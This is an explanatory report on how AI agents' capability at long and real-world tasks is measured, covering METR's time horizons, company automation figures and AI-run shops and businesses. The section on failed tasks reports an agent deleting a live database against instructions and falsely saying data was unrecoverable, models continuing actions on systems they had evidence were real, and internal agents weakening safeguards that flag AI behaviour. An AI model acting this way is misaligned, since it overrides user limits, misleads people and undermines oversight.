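METR had seen similar weaknesses in the first half of the year. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. The *Progress Report* describes agents as significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an opponent's actions. These weaknesses matter in running a shop, where a supplier may be bluffing and it takes months to learn whether a new product line was a good idea.

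One likely reason is that developers can more easily train models on tasks with quick, automatic checks. Another may be that agents get less feedback while working on tasks without such checks. Rahman and colleagues found that agents noticed their mistakes mostly when an error message alerted them, and a badly designed evaluation does not produce one. METR's results do not show how much each explanation contributes.

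Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought researchers needed to do much more work to understand why performance differs. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Estimating a doubling time requires many tasks on a common scale, and two kinds of judgment task are far too few.

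### Is a tenfold increase always the same step?

METR plots horizons on a scale where each doubling takes up the same distance, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, argue that the first rise is much easier. They reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve:

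ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2 t)

As before, p is the chance of success and t the human time for the task. Each model has its own ability α, while all models share the slope β and the function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's logistic curve assumes f is a straight line, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimate the shape of f from the data, requiring only that longer tasks are never easier on average.

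The resulting curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A typical task that takes a person 20 minutes is therefore barely harder for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. A small gain in ability can move a model's horizon across most of this range.

To check that they had not just fitted random variation, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups of related tasks, then repeatedly fitted the curve to four groups and predicted results for the fifth. Their predictions were better than the straight line's on all 12 measures of accuracy, although the advantage came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the criticism changes estimates of progress around the time of GPT-4 more than the estimates for 2026.

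It doesn't overturn the exponential trend either, which Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge. When they rescaled their ability scores α to match METR's chart, the two agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of models' ability at these tasks, even where the minutes and hours on its axis are misleading.

METR had tried curved fits earlier in 2026, but they did no better than a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate curve to each model, whereas their method combines the evidence from all models.

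Their warning about longer tasks is more relevant to the November results. The longest tasks in METR's January suite were about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If it levels off again, a small improvement could take a model's time horizon from 40 to 160 hours. If it rises more steeply, reaching even 80 hours could take a long time.

### Training on similar tasks

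*How to game the METR plot* raised another objection in December 2025. Most of the tasks that determined models' horizons at the time were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning jobs, and OpenAI had said publicly that it was training its Codex models for such work. Developers can also generate practice tasks or buy them from data vendors. The post argues that METR measures exactly what developers are trying to improve, so the results are unlikely to apply to other work. It doesn't accuse developers of targeting these skills to look better on METR's chart.

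METR can partly answer this, because about 85% of its tasks are private. Models usually have similar horizons with and without the public tasks, according to Barry's study for METR, but Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls by 40% without them, mostly because it did very well on RE-Bench's machine-learning tasks. A reduction of that size would shorten a 12-hour horizon to about seven hours.

Keeping tasks private makes it harder for models to memorize the answers, but it doesn't stop developers from training on similar tasks. METR itself limits its claims mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that OpenAI's and Google's internal data contradict extrapolations from METR's chart.

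Gains from training on similar tasks are still real, since a company that needs machine-learning code benefits from an agent that has practiced writing it. But the objection does undermine predictions about work that developers cannot easily turn into practice tasks. The judgment tasks in METR's update are early evidence that progress on such work is lagging.

### Longer horizons and reliability

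A 50% horizon of a working week means that the agent fails half the tasks of that length. METR still publishes no 99% horizon. It expects one to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Even if that is right, the level of the 99% horizon is very uncertain. The table shows what three curves predict for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
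|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (Ord's model) | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
| Logistic, with METR's average slope | 8 hours | 12 minutes |
| Logistic, with the flat slope first fitted to Opus 4.6 | 3 hours | 24 seconds |

If task horizons double every 3.6 months, the agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length 22 to 45 months after reaching 50%, depending on the curve. This assumes the shape of the curve stays the same. Reaching 99% could take longer if future gains come mostly on long tasks.

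Agents are more consistent on individual tasks than these averages suggest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same METR task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent and tasks of the same length were equally hard, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases. This consistency makes it easier to learn which jobs to give an agent, but a few successful attempts cannot establish 99% reliability. An agent with a 90% success rate would pass all six of METR's attempts 53% of the time.

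The horizons also don't show whether agents make fewer mistakes or repair more of them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines what METR's repeated runs can reveal about how the chance of failure changes during a task. It identifies five possible sources of bias, including correlated runs, errors in the human times and the removal of tasks because of their results. Its analysis also has to assume that difficulty varies by the same amount at every task length, whereas Nguyen and Fithian let this variation change with length. Step-by-step labels of the runs, like those of Rahman and colleagues, would be more direct evidence.

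## 2026: how often agents finish real work inside companies

Work inside a company often lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often coding agents finished tasks from the company's own researchers without anyone stepping in. The table shows the rates as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

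| Estimated human time | Finished without help in March | In October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of the two bands, reaches 50% success at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 50% horizon would then have doubled about every five months, compared with 3.6 months for recent models on METR's tasks. These figures are rough because each month's curve is based on only two points.

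As on METR's tasks, success fell more slowly with task length than it would at Ord's constant failure rate. At that rate, an agent that finishes 46% of tasks would finish 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's agents finished 35%.

OpenAI had announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That can be true even though agents finished only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, because the intern works under supervision and many of the tasks that researchers delegate are probably not well defined.

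### How OpenAI counted a success

OpenAI described an earlier version of its method in September, in a first report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent acting as a classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI used an estimate of the time a person would have needed as a stand-in for difficulty, whereas METR timed people on most of its shorter tasks. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so some details may have changed.

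The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This could make agents look better than they are, because outcomes are hardest to determine on tasks with no clear test of success, and agents tend to do worse on those tasks. The classifier can also be wrong, as the model judges that Rahman and colleagues tested often were. If the classifier had the same bias in March and October, it would distort the level in each month more than the increase between them.

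Agents' success rate on long tasks is much lower when only unassisted work counts. In the six months before the September report, someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. If an agent finishes 60% of its tasks and needs help with half of those, its unassisted success rate is 30%. A researcher who checks on the agent every hour may care more about the overall rate, but someone who wants to leave it running overnight needs to know the unassisted rate.

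The results also varied by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Some of the other 75% may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in, although *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents that figure as a failure rate.

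Monitoring may be easier partly because a training run produces measurements constantly, and an agent can report a problem without changing anything. Serving code has to work with many other programs, and a mistake may show up only under heavy use. OpenAI's two percentages don't show whether this explanation is right, and the monitoring tasks may just have been shorter.

### Better agents or different tasks?

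OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents between March and October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) likewise lists stronger models and better choices about what to delegate as possible reasons for the improvement.

A change in the mix of tasks can have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose agents always finish 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents have not improved.

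There is some evidence that the mix shifted this way. In September, OpenAI reported that agents' output had grown in every category of research work since January, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. These figures measure how much text agents produced, not the number of tasks, and they cover tasks of every length. OpenAI's researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer work, which could have lowered the success rate within each band if those tasks were vaguer. The changing mix could therefore have had a net effect in either direction.

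The researchers had several months to learn how to write instructions for agents, and the company's scaffolds also changed. Running the March and October agents on the same sample of tasks would show how much the agents had improved, and swapping their scaffolds would show how much of the improvement came from the models. OpenAI's figures measure the combined performance of the models, the scaffolds, and the people who chose the tasks and wrote the instructions.

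OpenAI's researchers found agents useful despite the failures. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices, and the 90th percentile reached $23,000. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers had at least four running at once at their daily peak. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep access to frontier agents for three months. The survey question was hypothetical, however, and agents can run for a long time without achieving much. In interviews, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop".

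When several agents work in parallel, a failed attempt may waste only some computing time, if someone notices the failure. Checking the results can be a large job. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others.

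### Google's code changes and Anthropic's index

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), an article on the release of Gemini 4 Argon, reports Google's measurements of individual code changes. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, so agents handled only about 12% alone.

The 12% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%. A single comment from an engineer may be enough to put a change among the 88%, and a code change can range from one line to a new program. But both companies' figures show that an agent can write most of the code and still depend on people to finish the work.

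Anthropic's index, a third measure, tracks how much of the company's AI research and development work Claude leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Because it measures how the company divides up its work, the share could be high even if supervisors caught many failures.

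Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, warned against reading too much into Anthropic's chart. Its highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. Narayanan expects that even if tasks were fully automated, people would still be needed for the hard-to-specify work between them. He cites software companies as a precedent. Many now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained.

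In a shop, the tasks might be ordering stock, answering customers and setting prices. An agent could do each of them well when asked and still not run the shop, if the owner has to notice that a supplier has become unreliable and decide what to do about it.

### Epoch's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI avoided the problem of a changing mix by giving different models the same jobs. Its Automation Reports use work that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch holds their work to the standard it expects of employees. Each task has a rubric that lists requirements, and an agent meets the standard only if it satisfies all of them.

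*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported results for six models in five categories of work. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tested six models, including the two in the title, and again none met the standard expected of an employee.

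Models that score 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they meet may be the easier ones. An agent can also meet most requirements and still often fail to meet all of them. By the p^n arithmetic, an agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten only 35% of the time.

The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples. They could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. Kinniment and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked models to design evaluations for METR.

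In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. The agent had a correct record of events but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it mistook a late delivery for a system failure. Someone who read only the agent's summary could easily have believed the finding.

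Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information. Epoch's designer made a simple one for the same task. A program could have checked the numbers in the agent's chart, but not whether the chart was readable.

Models have made progress on some of this work. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But removing tasks that models can do makes it more likely that no model will meet the standard on the remaining ones. Counting how many of the original tasks Epoch has handed over to agents would measure progress better.

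Epoch's standard also reflects one organization's particular style, and employees' first drafts often need revision too. In METR's blind test of code patches, even human work that projects had already accepted often failed a second review. A similar test of Epoch employees' work would show how far the agents fall short of it.

The Remote Labor Index, published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, applies an even stricter test to a wider range of work. Its 240 freelance projects come from 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. In the first results, the best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%) and GPT-5 on 1.7%. The most common faults were poor quality (45.6% of failures) and incomplete or malformed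 work (35.7%). These agents are more than a year older than the ones Epoch tested, so the results are a baseline and do not show what agents could do in late 2026.

### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

Ramez Naam bases his argument against extrapolating METR's chart on a comparison of three sets of 80% time horizons. The internal horizons come from OpenAI's and Google's data. The benchmark-based horizons are converted to METR time horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The third set comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people.

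| Benchmark-based or forecast 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the ECI, matched to the company's model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate from the ECI for the best model on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is plausible because the curve through the company's two October success rates reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, although this requires extending the curve far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks measured.

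By the same calculation, OpenAI's 80% horizon was already about 13 minutes in March, so it would have grown by only a quarter in seven months, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern. However, if OpenAI's researchers gave agents harder jobs as the agents improved, that would also have hidden some of the progress.

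One of the three objections Naam lists to the comparison is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. None of the benchmark-based figures in the table is a direct METR measurement, and converting one index into another adds error. But the gap remains without the ECI. METR first estimated the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, at about an hour, five times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes. For a newer agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the three curves compared earlier imply an 80% horizon of 3 to 13 hours, or 15 to 65 times the internal figure. A different index could change the ratio considerably but is unlikely to eliminate the gap.

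If Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, that could explain part of the 133-fold gap, because the best model on September 1 may not have been the one OpenAI's researchers were using. When Naam uses the benchmark estimate for OpenAI's own model instead, the ratio falls to 33, and Anthropic's lead cannot explain the remaining gap.

Anthropic has not published comparable success rates, so nobody outside the company can calculate the ratio for Claude. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam's point is that benchmarks and real work differ, so faster progress on benchmarks would not settle the question.

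The last objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. METR's tasks all have a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that has no fix, or to use data it has no permission to open. If 20% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent that finished all the others would only just reach 80% overall.

Based on OpenAI's October rates, if 10% of the tasks in both bands were impossible, the agent's 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, it would be about 44 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of two or three, which is a small part of the factor of 33.

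People also fail at some tasks that are possible. Hamilton's curve for METR's contractors shows 80% success on tasks of only about four minutes, although it is uncertain for tasks that short. An agent's 80% horizon of 12 minutes is less alarming if skilled newcomers would not do much better on the same tasks.

The biggest difference may be in how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR's times come from contractors new to the project, whereas OpenAI's estimates may describe a researcher who already knows the code. On four issues, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, 12 minutes of an insider's time would correspond to 1 to 3.6 hours of a contractor's, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between about 2-fold and 7-fold.

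If 20% of the tasks were also impossible, even the lowest ratio, 5, would leave a gap of only about 2.5. But four issues are a very small sample, and the correction would be wrong if OpenAI's estimates are already for someone new to the project.

Naam's comparison is good evidence against extrapolating METR's horizons to jobs inside a company. It is weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because most of the gap could come from differences in the tasks and in how their length was timed. The cause of the gap matters less to a company deciding what to delegate. Its employees are insiders and some of the jobs they assign will be badly specified, so its agents will succeed less often than METR's horizons suggest.

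### When a failed task does damage

A success rate counts all failures equally, although some leave a company far worse off than if the agent had not tried. Suppose an agent saves an hour on every task it finishes and succeeds 46% of the time, but one task in 1,000 causes damage that takes 500 hours to repair. Over 1,000 tasks, the agent saves 460 hours of work but creates 500 hours of repairs.

The best-known case of such damage happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. He wrote on X that it then ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover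 it.

The agent broke an explicit rule, took a destructive action and gave a false account of the consequences. The false account could have done the most lasting harm, because Lemkin might have believed it and given up on recovering the data. This is a single incident, so it doesn't show how often agents fail this way.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one. This separation protects the live data even if the model ignores an instruction.

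*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines several security tests in which Anthropic's models affected real systems outside the test. The instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models found evidence that the systems were real, but discounted it and continued their tasks. Anthropic judged this behavior reckless and found no attempt to conceal it.

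Like several agents in Vending-Bench, the models kept a false belief despite evidence against it, but here the belief came from their instructions. Claude Fable 5.2 showed the opposite tendency in Vending-Bench 2. An agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation can do damage because it thinks nothing is at stake, and one that mistakes real work for a test may do it badly.

An agent can also cause harm by finishing its task. EconoTimes, citing an incident report that OpenAI published in October, reports that two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. Rahman and colleagues had similarly found destructive actions in benchmark runs that counted as solved. A company that records only whether its agents finish their tasks would miss such cases, so it also needs a log of what the agents changed and a person or program to review it.

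## April to December 2026: agents run a shop, a café and online businesses

Counting finished tasks doesn't measure the work between them, such as noticing that a supplier has become unreliable. From April 2026 Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, gave agents whole businesses to run: a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and later 15 online companies. All of them lost money over the periods with available figures. New businesses often lose money, so a loss alone is weak evidence that an agent is brittle.

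### Luna's shop in San Francisco

Andon Market opened in April in Cow Hollow, an upscale shopping district. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave the agent, called Luna, $100,000, a company card and internet access. Andon Labs told Luna to open a store and make a profit. In August Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It monitored the shop through security cameras and dealt with people by email and phone.

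Luna handled the opening well. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone. According to Fortune (2026), it hired two full-time workers, who are formally employed by Andon Labs and have guaranteed pay.

In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna says it makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. Its examples include ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, making deals with artists and changing the staff schedule. It refers broken tools and strategic questions to a "Board" of humans. The post replied to readers who suspected a stunt. One had asked for logs of human and AI decisions, and a few examples chosen by the agent are a poor substitute for them.

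Its choice of stock was less successful. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) lists word games, tote bags and books about AI among the goods. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), written after an early visit, compared the shop to any other boutique with "mediocre home decor". A human owner could easily have made the same choices. It would be more worrying if the agent kept buying such goods after months of poor sales.

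An SFGate reporter visited the shop in September, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reproduces much of the resulting article. The shop is in a good location, but the reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. The clerk was not allowed to sell a can of Olipop soda, so the reporter had to order it from Luna by telephone. Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops, but it accepted the correction at once and completed the sale. The bigger problem was that ordering through Luna took more work than paying the clerk would have.

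Screens in the shop showed that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 in about five months, a loss of about $8,000 a month. The true loss may be larger, because Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff, and the balance may not include all the rent and wages. SFGate also reported that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. A cheaper model would reduce the loss even if it ran the shop no better.

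By December the shop had switched to Claude Fable 5.2. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows a tablet on the counter displaying the model's name and an unexplained figure of $26,247.21. If this is the remaining balance, the shop lost money faster in the autumn than in its first five months. If it is total sales since April, its sales averaged about $3,400 a month.

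The staff also kept some of Luna's mistakes from doing harm. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he was almost running the store himself alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because that would have left the sales floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. A saved note would have prevented the repeated requests.

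The clerk still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. Other workers were more hostile to the idea of an AI manager. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes descriptions of working under one as "nauseating and disgusting".

### The worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Before the dismissal, it had repeatedly warned the worker and arranged extra training, but had taken no formal action.

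Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that the worker had also tested Luna's authority. Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought them anyway. On another occasion, Luna told the worker to "STOP" because nobody else was watching the shop.

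Andon Labs wrote that the handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory". Asking Luna to search for it makes sense only if the policy might still have been stored somewhere. So Luna may have had the same problem as agents in the AI Village, which can search their history but do so only if they realize something is missing. A scaffold that added the handbook to every session would have prevented this problem.

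The lost policy explains only part of the delay, though. Luna was already issuing warnings about the lateness, and the sales lost while the shop was closed were a reason to act even without the policy. It may have been too accommodating, as Claudius was with discounts in Project Vend. Some patience was also defensible, because a dismissal is hard to reverse and warnings normally come first. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. That is plausible after 17 late arrivals, but no human manager faced the same case.

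After the company intervened, Luna recommended a replacement who might have been underqualified and had missed the first scheduled interview. Andon Labs thought this was hasty. The episode therefore doesn't show that the agent was consistently too lenient or too harsh. It also doesn't show when Luna would have acted without prompting, since the company raised the question and may have suggested the answer by the way it asked.

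### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, with an agent called Mona in charge. Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had a budget of about $21,000. Andon Labs told it to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Baristas made the food and coffee and received their instructions on Slack.

Like Luna, Mona was good at setting up the business. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, cites an Associated Press report that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, advertised jobs on LinkedIn and opened accounts with wholesalers. These tasks have clear endings, and a missing permit or a dead internet connection is easy to notice, whereas stocking a café is continuous work in which each order should depend on what is already on the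 shelves.

Mona did much worse at ordering. It bought too much bread on some days, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches.

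The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. A barista told the news agency AFP that ordering "isn't really [Mona's] strong suit", as reported in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* AFP's visit is some evidence from outside the company that the unwanted goods were real.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window. Once an old order is no longer in the window, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". This could explain duplicate orders and perhaps some of the surplus bread. A larger memory would probably not have stopped Mona from buying eggs it had no way to cook. It probably wouldn't have prevented the tomato purchase either, because Mona had correctly noticed the spoilage but chose a bad remedy.

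The oddest orders were not necessarily the most expensive. Gloves and napkins don't spoil, and buying them in bulk can even be sensible. If the staff used 20 gloves a day, 3,000 gloves would last five months. If 50 customers a day took two napkins each, the napkins would last two months. Ordering too much bread is worse because the café has to throw away what it doesn't sell, and the agent can repeat the mistake the next day.

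When Landymore's article appeared on May 12, the café had brought in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Andon Labs hoped that the spending was mostly setup costs. Three days later, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presented the first two weeks as a success. Strong sales and heavy spending are both common when a café opens. Reports of an AI-run café probably also attracted some customers who would not come back.

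Over two months, the café spent about $15,000 with suppliers and sold about $9,000 of food and drink. That is $1.67 on supplies for every dollar of sales, before rent and wages. Some of the supplies would last beyond those two months, but a café cannot survive at that ratio. An unusually expensive lease or slow permits would not explain it, because supplier bills include neither.

### A different model takes over in July

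In July, Andon Labs moved Mona from Gemini 3.1 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The café's location and type of business stayed the same, so the switch is the closest these trials come to a comparison between models. With GPT-5.5, Mona gave less away and controlled its orders more tightly, but it sometimes stopped reordering.

Suppose a café sells 30 sandwiches a day. Each sandwich needs a $1 bread roll and sells for $5 more than its ingredients cost. An agent that buys 45 rolls wastes $15 a day. An agent that forgets to buy any has a smaller supplier bill but loses $150. Tighter orders are therefore an improvement only if the café still has what its customers want, which you can't tell from the supplier bill alone.

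Other things had also changed by July. The café was three months old and had already made most of its setup purchases. Any new manager with gloves and napkins left over from the spring would have ordered fewer of them. Summer changes what people eat and drink, the initial publicity had ended, and the staff had three months' experience of correcting an AI manager. The café's history could also have influenced GPT-5.5's decisions, as earlier history did when newer models took over drifting runs in Menon and colleagues' experiments.

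The smaller number of giveaways is harder to explain by leftover stock or the season, so it is better evidence of a difference between the models. The interrupted reordering suggests that GPT-5.5 replaced one ordering problem with another. Andon Labs could separate the models' effects from those of the season by alternating the two models every few weeks, with the same tools and notes. It would also need to record how often the café ran out of something and how much food it threw away.

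### Fifteen online businesses

On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), in which agents had to invent their own businesses. It tested three current models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Each model ran five online businesses, with $1,000 for each. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a payment service, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agent could create sub-agents. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds. The agent had to deliver every order within 24 hours and offer something customers could not get just by asking a chatbot. It was supposed to work without human help.

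All 15 businesses lost money. The table shows each result as listed by Andon Labs.

| Model | Results of its five businesses |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Exhibit Volume −$18; Shack Atlas −$30; Nolan Drawing Office −$64; Jolly Take −$81; Gathered Portrait −$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Tacky & Bright −$95; Translated by Tomorrow −$104 (1 sale); Rescheck Desk −$134 (4 sales); Santa Picked Up −$177 (4 sales); Same Day Funeral Programs −$503 (2 sales) |
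| Gemini 4 Neon | Pine & Crew −$130; ClearLoad −$265 (1 sale); Hearthwish −$273; Giltpost −$303; DayRun Print −$311 |

The 12 sales brought in $825.91, and the businesses lost $2,742 in total. Each model's spending equals its revenue plus its losses, and dividing its revenue by its spending gives its revenue per dollar spent.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
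| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Total spending | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |
| Revenue per dollar spent | $0 | $0.41 | $0.09 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra came first even though it sold nothing. Fable had the highest revenue per dollar spent and Astra the lowest.

Fable's two products with the highest revenue were same-day funeral programs ($338) and energy-code reports for builders ($316). The funeral business had the highest revenue of all 15 businesses but also the largest loss, because the agent spent about $841 to make two sales.

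### Why doing nothing won

None of the three models came close to earning back what it spent on advertising, so the model that spent the least lost the least. An agent that left all five accounts untouched would have scored $0, a better result than any of the three.

Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs concluded that it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". This was the correct way to maximize the score over 77 hours, and a human manager who expected a bad return would also stop advertising. But a new business may advertise at a loss in its first days to find out which products people want. The ranking included the cost of getting that information but not its value after the test.

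The losses probably came mostly from advertising, though, rather than setup costs. Astra spent about $24 per business on everything except advertising. If Fable spent a similar amount, about $318 of its $342 per business went on advertising, which it would have had to keep buying to get more customers. Another month at the same return would have increased the losses, so Fable could have made a profit later only by learning to sell more for each dollar of advertising.

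All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people. It made 11 sales from roughly 650 clicks, while a 4% rate would have produced about 26. Such a large shortfall is unlikely to be chance, but customers may trust a three-day-old website less than an established one, even if a person built it.

At a 4% rate and the same average price, Fable's revenue would have been about $1,640 against spending of $1,711. It would have lost about $14 per business, plus any cost of delivering the additional orders. This supports Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business, but only for Fable, and only if the cost of the model is ignored.

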